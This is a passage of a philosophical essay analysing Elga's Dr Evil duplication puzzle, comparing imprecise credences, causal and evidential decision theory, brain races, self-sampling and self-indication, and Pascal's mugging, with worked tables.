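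Weatherson continues the story to show a problem with giving up the rule. Dr Evil has also made the Morgans immortal. Every fifty years he wipes their memories, and he writes the number of wipes so far on the right leg. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right one. If the left number is 57, only 58 right numbers are small enough and infinitely many are too large, so the probability is zero, as it would be for any other left number. But if the right number is 68, only 68 left numbers are too small and infinitely many are large enough, so the probability is one, as it would be for any other right number. Morgan can foresee that learning the left number would make her certain that it isn't at least as large as the right one, and that learning the right number would make her certain that it is. Ordinarily, if a claim would have the same probability whichever of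 several possibilities turned out to be true, it has that probability already. Morgan can't reason like that, and Weatherson finds this kind of reasoning more plausible than Elga's principle.

She can avoid the clash if her credences are inexact. Weatherson suggests that if she learns that the left number is small, she should think it is probably not the larger of the two, and that the bigger the number is, the wider her range of credences should be. She then has no fixed answer to foresee and adopt in advance.

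Dr Evil can still divide his credence evenly, since two credences of one half add up to one. Weatherson argues, with a story about Odysseus, that the mere possibility of endless copying raises Morgan's problem again, but the PDF has told Dr Evil that there is one duplicate. Someone who limits Elga's principle to finite numbers of copies can therefore still apply it to Dr Evil. An argument for an inexact credence with a single copy has to rest on the distinction between risk and uncertainty.

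### What Dr Evil should do

Let *p* be Dr Evil's credence that he is the original. Refusing gains him *g* if he is the original and loses him *t* if he is the copy, so compared with giving in it is worth

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*t*.

If *p* is exactly 1/2, Dr Evil should refuse if *g* is larger than *t* and give in if *g* is smaller. Suppose instead that *p* is the range from 0.2 to 0.8, and *g* is 100. The table shows the value of refusing at the middle and both ends of that range.

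| Loss to the copy (*t*) | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −60 | 0 | +60 |
| 1,000 | −780 | −450 | −120 |

When *t* is 1,000, refusing is worse than surrendering at every credence in the range. Every member of the committee would surrender, so Dr Evil should surrender even if he has no exact credence.

When *t* is 100, the committee is split and there is no verdict, which is different from a tie. If *p* were exactly 0.5, the two acts would be equally good, and raising *g* from 100 to 101 would make refusing better. With *p* anywhere in [0.2, 0.8], the same increase shifts the range of values for refusing from [−60, +60] to [−59.8, +60.8], so the committee is still split.

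*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing when a probability is known only to lie within a range. They all assume that the act doesn't affect the probabilities, which is true here because Dup exists whatever Dr Evil does. Under one of the more permissive rules, an act is acceptable unless some other act is better at every probability in the range. Under another, an act is acceptable if it is best at some probability in the range. These two rules give the same result when there are only two acts to choose from, and here they permit Dr Evil to do either.

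Under the cautious rule, which Troffaes calls Γ-maximin, Dr Evil finds the worst expected value of each act across the range of probabilities and picks the act whose worst value is higher. Refusing has a worst value of −60. Giving in is worth 0 whether or not he is the copy, so he gives in.

That result depends on counting giving in as zero for both men, which made no difference to the earlier calculations. Suppose instead that the original gets −100 for surrendering, because he goes to prison, and 0 for staying free, while the copy gets +50 for surrendering and −50 for refusing. The values of *g* and *t* are still 100. But the worst expected value of giving in is now −70, at *p* = 0.8, while the worst for refusing is only −40, at *p* = 0.2, so the cautious man refuses. Caution therefore favours surrender only if surrendering as the original is not itself one of the outcomes he dreads. When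 *t* is 1,000, the choice of zero doesn't matter, because refusing is worse at every point in the range and so also has the lower worst value.

The cautious rule can also lead to odd choices when there are more than two options. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and the cautious bettor chooses a guaranteed 2.35 over several bets on the toss. Yet for every chance in that range, at least one of the bets has a higher expected value than 2.35. Troffaes considers the rule appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

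### Does an inexact credence make sense?

In his 2010 paper, Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have inexact credences, because there is no good account of how to act on them. He imagines two bets, offered one right after the other to someone who knows that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5, so turning down both is irrational.

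Suppose the bets are on the claim "I am the original", and Dr Evil's credence in it is the interval [0.2, 0.8]. The expected value of each bet, taken alone, then ranges from −$5 to +$10. A permissive rule allows him to refuse A and then refuse B, and if he is cautious and considers each bet separately, he will refuse both.

Elga considers a stricter rule, under which people act on the midpoint of their range. For Dr Evil the midpoint is 0.5, so he would act as if he had accepted the indifference principle, and the inexact credence would have no point. Elga also rejects rules that forbid refusing both bets but allow refusing either one alone. If a woman cares only about money, he argues, the bet she turned down a minute ago can't affect whether she should take the one she is offered now.

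Elga's claim that no rule works was too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chandler, and Sahlin and Weirich, pointed to a rule for inexact credences that prohibits refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele think this rule gives strange results in other problems, and they defend rules that permit refusing both. Weatherson, in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, judges all the earlier proposals incoherent and offers a more modest one. The dispute matters less to Dr Evil than to a gambler, because Dr Evil has a single choice and no second bet to combine it with.

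### Raising the stakes

An inexact credence removes the exact threshold at which Dr Evil should change his mind. Whether it also makes him harder to threaten depends on the decision rule he uses. In the next table, *g* is still 100 and giving in has a value of zero for both men.

| Dr Evil's credence and rule | He gives in if *t* is more than |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 100 |
| [0.2, 0.8], giving in only if that is better across the whole range | 400 |
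| [0.2, 0.8], with the cautious rule | 25 |

An agent who surrenders only when his whole committee agrees can hold out against threats up to four times as bad as the one that would make Elga's Dr Evil surrender. But for any *t* between 25 and 400, he may refuse, but is not required to, and surrendering would be just as reasonable. A cautious agent gives in to milder threats than someone who thinks the odds are even. The PDF can make either agent surrender by threatening something bad enough, and torture is presumably more than four times as bad as losing a scheme to blow up the Earth.

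Weatherson also allows a range of [0, 1]. With that range, Dr Evil is never obliged to surrender if he does so only when every probability in the range favors it, because the range includes certainty that he is the original. But evidence short of proof can't change this range. Suppose the replica were imperfect and Dr Evil found a scratch on his control panel that was ten times more likely in the lab than on the moon. If his credence in being the original started at [0.2, 0.8], it would fall to between about 0.02 and 0.29. If it started at [0, 1], it would stay there. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes from cases like this that [0, 1] is never a legitimate state of belief. If Dr Evil's range has to stop somewhere below 1, a sufficiently terrible threat will always give him reason to surrender.

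## How many copies does it take to make giving in rational?

The PDF can strengthen its threat by making the torture worse or, if equal credence holds, by making more copies. Suppose Dr Evil knows that it has made *n* copies, all reading the same message as he is. He then has a credence of 1/(*n* + 1) in being each of the *n* + 1 people in his position, so the odds that he is a copy are *n* to 1.

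### Odds of n to 1

A selfish man who follows causal decision theory looks at what his own act would bring about in each position he might occupy. If he is the original, refusing gains him *g*. If he is a copy, refusing costs him *t* and does nothing to the bomb. Compared with giving in, refusing is therefore worth

(*g* − *nt*) / (*n* + 1).

He should give in when *nt* is greater than *g*. When the two are equal, it doesn't matter which he does.

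Suppose Dr Evil gains *g* = 100 by refusing if he is the original, and loses *t* by refusing if he is a copy. If *t* is 10, one copy is not enough to make giving in rational, because refusing is worth (100 − 10)/2 = 45. With ten copies, refusing and giving in have equal expected value. With eleven, he has one chance in twelve of being the original, so refusing has an expected gain of about 8.3 and an expected loss of about 9.2, and he should give in. If *t* is 1,000, one copy is enough, because refusing is then worth (100 − 1,000)/2 = −450.

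With one copy, *t* has to be greater than *g*, which is the condition Azhar and colleagues give for surrender. With more copies, a milder punishment is enough. A pinprick with a *t* of 0.01 would make Dr Evil surrender if there were more than 10,000 copies. So small a punishment can outweigh a plan worth 100 because he would then be 99.99% sure that he has no bomb and so no plan to abandon.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the same kind of calculation to Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists usually take both boxes, because nothing they do now can change the contents.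 But suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Taking only the opaque box is then better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues stress that an agent who may be a simulation can influence either the real choice or the prediction, "but not both". Dr Evil is in the same position, since his act can affect either the bomb or a copy's punishment. But their calculation counts the real agent's winnings as a gain even if the one choosing is the simulation. It isn't obvious that a copy of Dr Evil would care that much about what the real Dr Evil achieves.

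### What Dr Evil wants

Armstrong (2011) argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that agents' decisions in such puzzles depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another. For Dr Evil, it matters whether he minds only his own torture or everyone's, and whether he wants the Earth destroyed or wants to destroy it himself.

These differences affect the answer if he follows evidential decision theory. Suppose the original and all the copies are sure to choose alike. If he refuses, he then learns that everybody has refused, so the bomb will go off and the PDF will torture every copy. How good or bad this news is depends on what he wants. The last two columns of the table assume that *g* is 100.

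| Decision theory | What he wants | He gives in when | Copies needed if *t* = 10 | Copies needed if *t* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Any of the wishes below | *nt* > *g* | 11 | 1 |
| Evidential | The Earth destroyed, whoever he is, and no torture for himself | *tn*/(*n* + 1) > *g* | No number is enough | 1 |
| Evidential | To destroy the Earth himself, and no torture for himself | *nt* > *g* | 11 | 1 |
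| Evidential | The Earth destroyed, and no torture for any copy | *nt* > *g* | 11 | 1 |

The causal reasoner has the same threshold throughout because he counts only what his own act causes. If he is a copy, he can't destroy the Earth, even if he wants to. He can't protect the other copies either, because the PDF punishes each copy for its own refusal. So a kind causal reasoner who *knew* he was the original would have no reason to surrender, since that wouldn't save anybody. To exploit his kindness, the PDF would have to punish Dup for what Dr Evil does.

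The evidential reasoner in the second row wants the Earth destroyed even if he is a copy in the lab. If he refuses, he can be sure it will be destroyed, so he counts the whole of *g*. His chance of being one of the torture victims is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is always less than 1. When *t* is 10 and *g* is 100, his expected loss from refusing is therefore less than 10, and he is certain to gain 100. He will refuse however many copies there are unless *t* is greater than *g*. If *t* is 150, he refuses when there is one copy, is indifferent when there are two, and gives in when there are three, whereas the causal reasoner gives in when there is only one.

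If someone wants to destroy the Earth himself, learning that the original and all the copies will refuse is good news for him only if he is the original. The chance of that is 1/(*n* + 1), so he weights the value of destroying the Earth by that chance and the harm of torture by the chance that he is a copy, *n*/(*n* + 1). His threshold for giving in is therefore the same as the causal reasoner's.

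The man in the last row doesn't mind which of the people he is. If everyone refuses, the bomb goes off and *n* people each lose *t*, so he compares the total loss, *nt*, with *g*.

The causal threshold matches that of the man who cares about everyone because the causal reasoner adds up the effects that each person's choice would have if he were that person, and gives each the same weight, 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing everything by *n* + 1 doesn't change which side is larger, so he is in effect comparing the same totals. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) contains a related proof about Sleeping Beauty, a woman whom experimenters wake a different number of times depending on a coin toss, wiping her memory in between. If she weights her credence in each outcome of the toss by the number of awakenings it leads to, and follows causal decision theory, she maximizes her expected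 total payoff over all the awakenings, assuming that the payoffs of the separate awakenings add up. People disagree about whether Beauty should have such credences, but their dispute is about the coin, and Cooper and colleagues note that both sides divide their credence evenly among copies within one world.

The two theories give different advice only when Dr Evil and his copies all want the Earth destroyed but each cares only about his own pain. Suppose there are eleven copies and *t* is 10. If all twelve men are causal reasoners with these wishes, they all give in and nobody gains anything. If they had all refused, the original would have had 100 and each copy 100 − 10 = 90, so every one of them would have been better off by his own standards. This is the twins' dilemma again, with twelve players. The causal reasoner can reply that, whatever the others do, a copy who gives in spares himself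 the punishment and doesn't affect the bomb.

An evidential reasoner can have reason to refuse even if the copies' choices don't match perfectly. Let *c* be the probability that the original refuses if a given copy refuses, minus the probability that the original refuses if that copy gives in. It is 1 if they always choose alike and 0 if their choices are independent. The man in the second row then gives in when *n*(*t* − *cg*) is greater than *g*. If *t* is 10 and *g* is 100, he gives in to 11 copies when *c* is 0, but it takes 51 when *c* is 0.08, and no number is enough when *c* is 0.1. So a slight correlation is enough for him to refuse however many copies there are, provided the punishment is mild compared with what he hopes to gain.

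Neither theory is plain common sense. In Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University*, Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger in special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches and predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it prepares to shock him if he does and to shock him harder from a distance if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, it gives no shock either way, but plays a pleasant tune if he touches it. The outlet's program is already set by the time he reaches it, and under either program he does better by touching it. Yet he constantly gets shocked, while people who ignore the outlets never do.

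Professor Causey's colleague, Professor Evidentia, is an altruist who wants to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. A machine gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it predicted that Evidentia would now hold back, so firing would be evidence that the visitor was spared. A kind evidential reasoner who was certain that he was on the moon might surrender for a similar reason, since his surrender would be good news about Dup. Both professors look foolish, but each points out that many decision theorists would agree with them. In a note, Elga says the two choices differ only in superficial details, so our intuitions must be wrong about at least one of them. He adds that a defender of either theory has to explain where the intuitions against it come from.

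### The brain race

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion about Dr Evil, because Dr Evil could have prepared a defence. Before the message arrived, Dr Evil could have filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own, and arranged for each to be tortured if it ever surrendered. On reading the message, he ought to be confident that he is one of those brains, and so ought not to surrender. The PDF could have prevented this by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil could have made millions. Elga calls this escalation a "brain race", a name he credits to Stephanie Lewis.

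Let *m* be the number of these guards, and suppose that a guard who surrenders loses the same *t* as a PDF copy who refuses. For a selfish causal reasoner, refusing is now worth

(*g* − *nt* + *mt*) / (*n* + *m* + 1),

so he gives in only when (*n* − *m*)*t* is greater than *g*.

Suppose *g* = 100 and *t* = 1,000. Dr Evil surrenders if Dup is the only copy and he has made no guards. If he has made 300 guards, there are 302 people in his position, and he is over 99% sure that he is a guard. The left side of the comparison is then (1 − 300) × 1,000 = −299,000, so he refuses. If the PDF has 3,000 copies instead of one, the left side is (3,000 − 300) × 1,000 = 2,700,000, and he surrenders. He would refuse again if he had made two million guards.

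To make Dr Evil give in, the PDF needs its threatened copies to outnumber his guards by more than *g*/*t*, however many guards there are. With these stakes, 301 copies are enough against 300 guards, and 2,000,001 against two million. If the numbers are equal, the guards and the threatened copies cancel out, and Dr Evil refuses for the sake of *g*. An evidential reasoner who wants the Earth destroyed whoever he is would be harder to beat, because he compares (*n* − *m*)*t*/(*n* + *m* + 1) with *g*. The lead needed against him grows with the number of guards, and if he had 300, the PDF would need 367 copies.

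Both sides could also compete by making the punishments worse. A guard who faces torture twice as bad counts for two.

The guards pose a practical problem for Dr Evil. Since everyone chooses alike, a guard surrenders only if Dr Evil does, and the PDF can then walk into the station and free the guards. Dr Evil would need a machine that punished them before anyone could stop it. If the PDF's lab is on Earth, the PDF has a similar problem, because Dup refuses only if Dr Evil does, and the lab will then soon be destroyed.

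The referee objected that Dr Evil remembers making the guards, and so would know that he was the original. If this were right, he could refuse without any guards, and the race would never start. Elga replied that the memory shows what Dr Evil did, but not whether the person remembering it is Dr Evil.

For that reply to work, the guards must remember making guards, or Dr Evil could tell that he wasn't one of them. For the PDF's threat to work, its copies must remember it too. If the PDF had copied Dr Evil before he built the guards and hadn't updated the copy, anyone who remembered building them could rule out being Dup. In Elga's story, the PDF guarantees that Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, so Dr Evil can't rule out being Dup this way.

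### Is the race an objection to equal credence?

Elga is troubled by the idea that the Earth's survival could depend on which side makes more brains. This discomfort might be a reason to reject equal credence, or to accept it but not act on it. Or a race to make more brains might just be a strange consequence of correct principles.

Schwarz makes a similar complaint in his post *Indifference*, where he says that a sceptic with skill and money could win any argument by building vats. If equal credence is right, other people can change what you ought to believe about yourself by manufacturing brains. But people can often change what others ought to believe by changing the facts. If counterfeiters have put 300 perfect forgeries into circulation for every genuine banknote, you should think the note in your wallet is probably forged, however annoying it is that criminals can do this to you.

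The comparison isn't perfect, because a banknote reaches your wallet by circulating through shops, and no such process drew Dr Evil from a pool of brains. Adlam would say that this is why Dr Evil's credence has no odds to match. But that objection already applies to dividing credence evenly between Dr Evil and a single copy, and the race doesn't strengthen it.

Counting copies can be reasonable. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) says many people find it absurd to change the odds of a coin toss because one result would lead to more copies. But it assumes that if 999 of your thousand copies woke in blue rooms, you had a 99.9% chance of being one of them. The brain race needs only this second kind of counting, because Dr Evil knows how many brains there are.

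Weatherson notices a loophole in the wording of Elga's principle that would let Dr Evil ignore how many copies there are. The principle compares complete situations, specified down to the last physical detail. Suppose Dr Evil hears of a new element whose half-life could be any length of time between one and two nanoseconds. With so many possible values, he has zero credence in each exact one, and therefore in each complete situation. Each situation on the moon then gets the same credence as its counterpart in the lab, so he satisfies the principle even if he is certain that he is on the moon. Weatherson thinks Elga should close the loophole with a broader principle that applies directly to being on the moon and being in the lab.

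Weatherson's own inexact credences could end the race. He requires the committee of opinions as a whole to treat all the copies alike, but each member can still strongly favour one. With eleven people in Dr Evil's position, there could be eleven members, each 90% confident of being a different person and dividing the other 10% equally among the rest. With *t* at 10 and *g* at 100, refusing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89 according to the member that favours being the original. If the PDF made a million copies, a similar but larger committee would still have a member that put the value of refusing at 89. The members would therefore never all favour surrender, and Dr Evil could refuse however many copies the PDF made. But he would have to accept that 90% confidence in being the original need not be ruled out even when there are a million perfect copies of him.

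The race can also arise when the agent knows who he is. Suppose an evidential reasoner is certain that he is on the moon and cares about every brain as much as about himself. If he refuses, so do all the others, and *n* copies suffer. If he surrenders, *m* guards suffer. He gives in when (*n* − *m*)*t* is greater than *g*, the same formula as for the selfish man. To him the brains are hostages held by the two sides. Creating people to hold them hostage is horrible, but it's understandable that he would mind 3,000 victims more than 300. Since he has no doubt about who he is, rejecting equal credence wouldn't protect him from the race.

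A selfish man who accepts equal credence, and is 99% sure that he is a guard and that surrender means torture for him, needs a reason to ignore this when he chooses. He might say that he should have resolved in advance to ignore such threats, or that giving in rewards people for manipulating him. Those would be reasons to refuse even if he had the odds right. The race alone isn't such a reason, because it shows only that he would act differently if there were different brains.

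The result still seems strange, and Elga's later advice about intuitions suggests looking for the source of that reaction. Readers know which man has the bomb, so he looks superstitious to them when he gives up, or holds firm, because of brains that can't touch his controls. Dr Evil doesn't know that he is that man. For all he can tell, he is one of those brains, and their number is the best information he has about what will happen to him. Readers also care about the Earth, and it is disturbing that its survival should depend on how many vats each side can build. Dr Evil is selfish and doesn't care whether the Earth survives, so its survival gives him no reason to change his credences or his choice.

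## What if the copies may not exist?

Elga's Dr Evil can't doubt the message, because he knows the PDF never sends false ones. Suppose instead that the PDF sometimes bluffs. It writes that it has made *n* copies of him. Either the copies exist and are all reading the message too, or there are none and he is the only reader. Let *q* be the credence that a well-informed outsider should have that the copies exist. The outsider could be a PDF clerk who sent the letter to the moon and doesn't know what happened in the lab.

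The indifference principle no longer settles what Dr Evil should believe. Azhar and colleagues say the principle is for someone who is confident that his world contains more than one person in his state, and Dr Evil isn't confident of that. He can use it to divide his credence among the readers on the assumption that the copies exist. But because it applies only to situations within one possible world, it doesn't limit how much credence he should give to the copies' existence.

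Weatherson's broader version of the principle doesn't help, because it requires equal credence in two positions only if every possible world with somebody in one also has somebody in the other. That condition fails here, since a world without copies has a man on the moon but nobody in the lab.

### Counting worlds or counting people

In the simplest case, the PDF truthfully reports that it tossed a fair coin and built one copy if the coin landed heads. Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) compares two rules that Dr Evil could use.

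Under the self-sampling assumption, Dr Evil reasons as if he were a random pick from the observers in his reference class in the actual world, which for now we take to be the original and any copies. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) explains that someone who follows this rule starts with ordinary odds for what the world is like, and only then takes account of his own position in it. Everyone in the class reads the message however the coin lands, so reading it is no evidence about the coin. His credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, which he splits equally between being the original and being the copy, so his credence in being the copy is 1/4.

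Under the self-indication assumption, he also weights each possible world by the number of such observers it contains. The heads world has two readers and the tails world has one, so his credence in being each of the three possible readers is 1/3. Armstrong gets the same two numbers for Sleeping Beauty's credence that it is Tuesday, if she always wakes on Monday and wakes again on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails.

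The general formulas take one more step. Under self-sampling, Dr Evil has a credence of *q* that the copies exist, and a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of that goes to being one of them:

*qn* / (*n* + 1).

Under self-indication, the world with copies gets a weight of *q*(*n* + 1) and the world without them a weight of 1 − *q*. These add up to 1 + *qn*, and the copies account for *qn* of it. His credence in being a copy is therefore

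*qn* / (1 + *qn*).

If *q* is 0.01 and the PDF claims 1,000 copies, the first formula gives about 1% and the second about 91%.

The rules give different answers because one counts histories and the other counts readers. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely histories, and the PDF made its thousand copies in only one. In the other 99, the only reader is the original. But the hundred histories contain 100 originals and 1,000 copies, so 1,000 of the 1,100 readers are copies. Armstrong makes the same observation about Sleeping Beauty, where the long-run frequencies depend on whether one counts experiments or awakenings. He concludes that we can't use frequencies to choose between the rules.

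The choice of rule can reverse Dr Evil's decision. In the table, he is a selfish causal reasoner who gains *g* = 100 by refusing if he is the original, with *q* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000.

| Assumption | Credence in being a copy | Value of refusing if *t* = 1,000 | He gives in if *t* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1.0% | +89 | 9,910 |
| Self-indication | 90.9% | −900 | 10 |

Under self-indication, he gives in when *qnt* is greater than *g*. This is the earlier threshold with the expected number of copies, *qn*, in place of *n*.

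An evidential reasoner who cares about every copy arrives at that threshold without using self-indication. If he refuses, he gains *g* and expects a total loss of *qnt*, which is 10,000 here. He therefore surrenders, although he may be 99% sure that he is on the moon. Armstrong remarks that an evidential reasoner who uses self-sampling generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses self-indication. That is true here of the reasoner who cares about every copy, but not of one who wants the Earth destroyed whoever he is and minds only his own torture. This second reasoner refuses, because he is sure to gain 100 and expects to lose only about 10.

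### Bluffing about the number

The PDF can write "a million copies" as easily as "one copy". Whether the bigger number makes a better threat depends on the rule Dr Evil uses and on how quickly his trust in the PDF falls as it claims more copies.

The next table shows his credence that he is a copy if an outsider would give 1% credence to the claim that there is a single copy. In the last two columns, claims of more copies are less credible.

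| Copies claimed | Self-sampling, *q* always 1% | Self-indication, *q* always 1% | Self-indication, *q* = 1%/√*n* | Self-indication, *q* = 1%/*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.99% | 91% | 1% |

Under self-sampling, Dr Evil's credence that he is a copy can't exceed *q*, his credence that copies exist, however many copies are claimed. Under self-indication, a large enough number of claimed copies, *n*, can make him almost certain that he is a copy unless *q* falls at least as fast as 1/*n*, so that a claim of ten times as many copies is at most a tenth as credible.

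It is reasonable for *q* to fall somewhat. Brains, vats and replica battlestations are expensive, and a PDF that could afford ten might not be able to afford ten thousand. But it isn't obvious that *q* should fall so fast. If the PDF had a machine that could make a thousand copies, making a million might only require running it for longer, and Dr Evil would hardly think the larger claim was a thousand times less likely.

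Inflated claims cause a similar problem in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill more people than there are atoms in the known universe. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can increase the number of victims much faster than the threat's probability falls, so the expected loss of life still far outweighs the five dollars.

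Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. His mugger first promises Pascal a large multiple of the ten livres in his wallet. Pascal puts the probability of receiving 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, but says that a promise of 20,000 is much less credible. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this. Instead, the mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he would keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Because this probability covers promises of every size, the mugger only has to name a large enough reward, and he settles on 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The PDF could try the same trick by asking Dr Evil how likely it is that the PDF has a machine that makes any number of copies at the press of a button.

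A selfish Dr Evil who uses self-indication is in a worse position than Pascal. Pascal's chance of a reward stays tiny while the reward grows, so he could escape by ignoring tiny probabilities or by limiting how much he values happy days. Neither would help Dr Evil, because his punishment stays at *t* while his credence that he will suffer it grows with the number of copies mentioned in the PDF. Self-sampling protects him against large numbers of copies, but not against threats of worse torture. With *q* at 1%, he gives in once *t* is about a hundred times *g*.

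Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) discusses a remedy from the economist Robin Hanson, who would penalize the probability of any claim that one person controls the fate of a great many others. With that penalty, the importance of the mugger's claim depends on the evidence for it rather than the number of lives. Yudkowsky finds the resulting state of mind odd, but can't see a better alternative.

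A penalty of 1/*n* on *q* would protect Dr Evil too, as the last column of the table shows, but Hanson's reason for the penalty doesn't apply to his case. If one person controls the fate of a thousand others, being that person would be much more surprising than being one of the thousand. Pascal's mugger needs the victim to believe he is the person in control, whereas the PDF wants Dr Evil to fear that he is one of the thousand. So Dr Evil needs a separate reason to doubt that the copies exist, such as the resources needed to make them.

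*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that someone committed to ignoring all blackmail would escape Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's, who offers a reward. Such a commitment would change what Dr Evil does about the PDF's claim, but not whether he should believe it.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to self-indication is a thought experiment from *Anthropic Bias*. Physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between two remaining, equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because his own existence already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times more likely.

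Bostrom also imagines a case much closer to the PDF's bluff. A fortune wheel has a one in a thousand chance of causing a million observers to be created, and otherwise there is only one. Someone who uses self-indication and finds that he exists should be about 99.9% sure that the unlikely outcome occurred. Bostrom thinks this is wrong, because nothing the person sees is surprising if he is the only observer. He adds that self-indication would make people certain that the universe is infinite, provided they thought it possible at all. In his view, people should regard themselves as a sample from the observers who actually exist, because nobody could have found out that he didn't exist.

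Ken Olum has defended self-indication against objections of this kind. Bostrom and Ćirković reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that his defence fails.

Armstrong notes that the philosopher's argument fails if each universe contains only one such philosopher. He is more likely to exist in the larger universe, but less likely to be that particular observer, and the two effects cancel. They don't cancel for Dr Evil, because every extra observer the PDF claims to have made is reading the same letter. Armstrong's own solution is to ask how the philosopher should bet instead of what he should believe. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, while one who cares about the total winnings of all his counterparts should bet heavily on the larger universe, because many more of them would win. This makes the philosopher's confidence look less absurd, but it doesn't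 settle how confident a selfish Dr Evil should be that he is a copy.

Self-sampling also has an odd consequence. Suppose Dr Evil finds proof that he is on the moon, but still doesn't know whether there are copies in the lab. Under self-indication, his credence in the copies goes back to 1%, the same as the clerk's. Under self-sampling, it drops to about 1 in 100,000, because he was very unlikely to turn out to be the original if there were a thousand copies, and certain to be if there were none.

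So he becomes far more confident than the clerk that the lab is empty, although he knows no more about the lab than the clerk does. The doomsday argument has the same form. If humanity were going to last for a very long time, you would be surprisingly early among all the humans who ever live, so humanity will probably end soon. Bostrom shows that self-indication exactly cancels this argument, but he doesn't think that is a good enough reason to accept self-indication.

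In the case of the PDF's letter, the disagreement with the clerk seems a worse result than Dr Evil's strong suspicion that he is a copy. The presumptuous philosopher claims to settle a question in physics by reasoning alone, whereas Dr Evil has received a letter saying that a thousand people are in his position, and is only giving weight to what would follow for him if the letter were true.

### Who else belongs in the reference class?

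The 1% that Dr Evil gets from self-sampling depends on including only the original and his copies in the reference class. Suppose he also counts *k* people who received no such message and who exist whether or not the PDF made any copies. Reading the message is then evidence that there are copies, because a larger share of the class reads it if there are. With no copies, 1 of the *k* + 1 people reads it. With *n* copies, *n* + 1 of the *n* + 1 + *k* people do.

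With *q* at 0.01 and *n* at 1,000, his credence in being a copy changes as follows:

| Other people counted (*k*) | Credence in being a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% |

The more people he counts, the closer he gets to the result of self-indication. Armstrong describes the same effect in general terms and calls it puzzling, because the limits of the class can seem arbitrary. If *g* is 100 and *t* is 1,000, refusing and giving in have equal value with nine extra people, and with ten he should give in. Under self-indication, adding people makes no difference, as long as the class includes everyone he might be.

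Dr Evil can't leave out people who received no message just because he knows he isn't one of them, as an example in *Anthropic Bias* shows. Suppose you know that you are a Swede but not whether Sweden has more people than the United States. Bostrom thinks that finding yourself a Swede is then some evidence that Sweden has more people, even though you are certain you aren't American. By the same reasoning, finding yourself reading the PDF's letter is some evidence that it has many readers.

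Bostrom also warns that self-sampling often gives wrong results if there are "outsiders", people who belong in the reference class but whom the reasoner ignores. He doesn't say exactly who belongs, but the class can't be so wide that it includes rocks or so narrow that it excludes everyone born before you. He thinks the choice between those limits is unavoidably partly subjective, and that one person may use different classes at different times. Dr Evil could therefore refuse the PDF's demand by drawing the class narrowly, but he would need a better reason for drawing it that way than that it lets him refuse.

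### Odysseus and the die

In the cases so far, the PDF made either *n* copies or none. Weatherson adapts an old puzzle, the shooting room, into a story where the number of copies has no limit. Dr Evil, who does the copying this time, tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands 6. If it doesn't, he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, and tell them the same story. He will then roll again, and either torture both duplicates or make two duplicates of each. Each new group is twice as large as the last, and the process continues until a 6 comes up. If no 6 ever comes up, he will torture everyone, but the chance of that is zero.

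The man hearing the story could belong to any group. He reasons that, whichever group he is in, he will be tortured if the next roll is a 6, so the probability is 1 in 6. Then he works out what share of all the Odysseuses are tortured. If the first roll is a 6, there is one Odysseus and Dr Evil tortures him. If the 6 comes on the second roll, Dr Evil tortures two out of three, and if it comes on the third, four out of seven. The share is always more than half, so the probability of torture seems to be above 1/2.

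A shorter game, worked out for this report, shows where the two calculations differ. In this game, Dr Evil stops after three rolls and releases the last group if no roll is a 6.

| First 6 | Chance | People in all | Tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll 1 | 36/216 | 1 | 1 |
| Roll 2 | 30/216 | 3 | 2 |
| Roll 3 | 25/216 | 7 | 4 |
| None | 125/216 | 7 | 0 |

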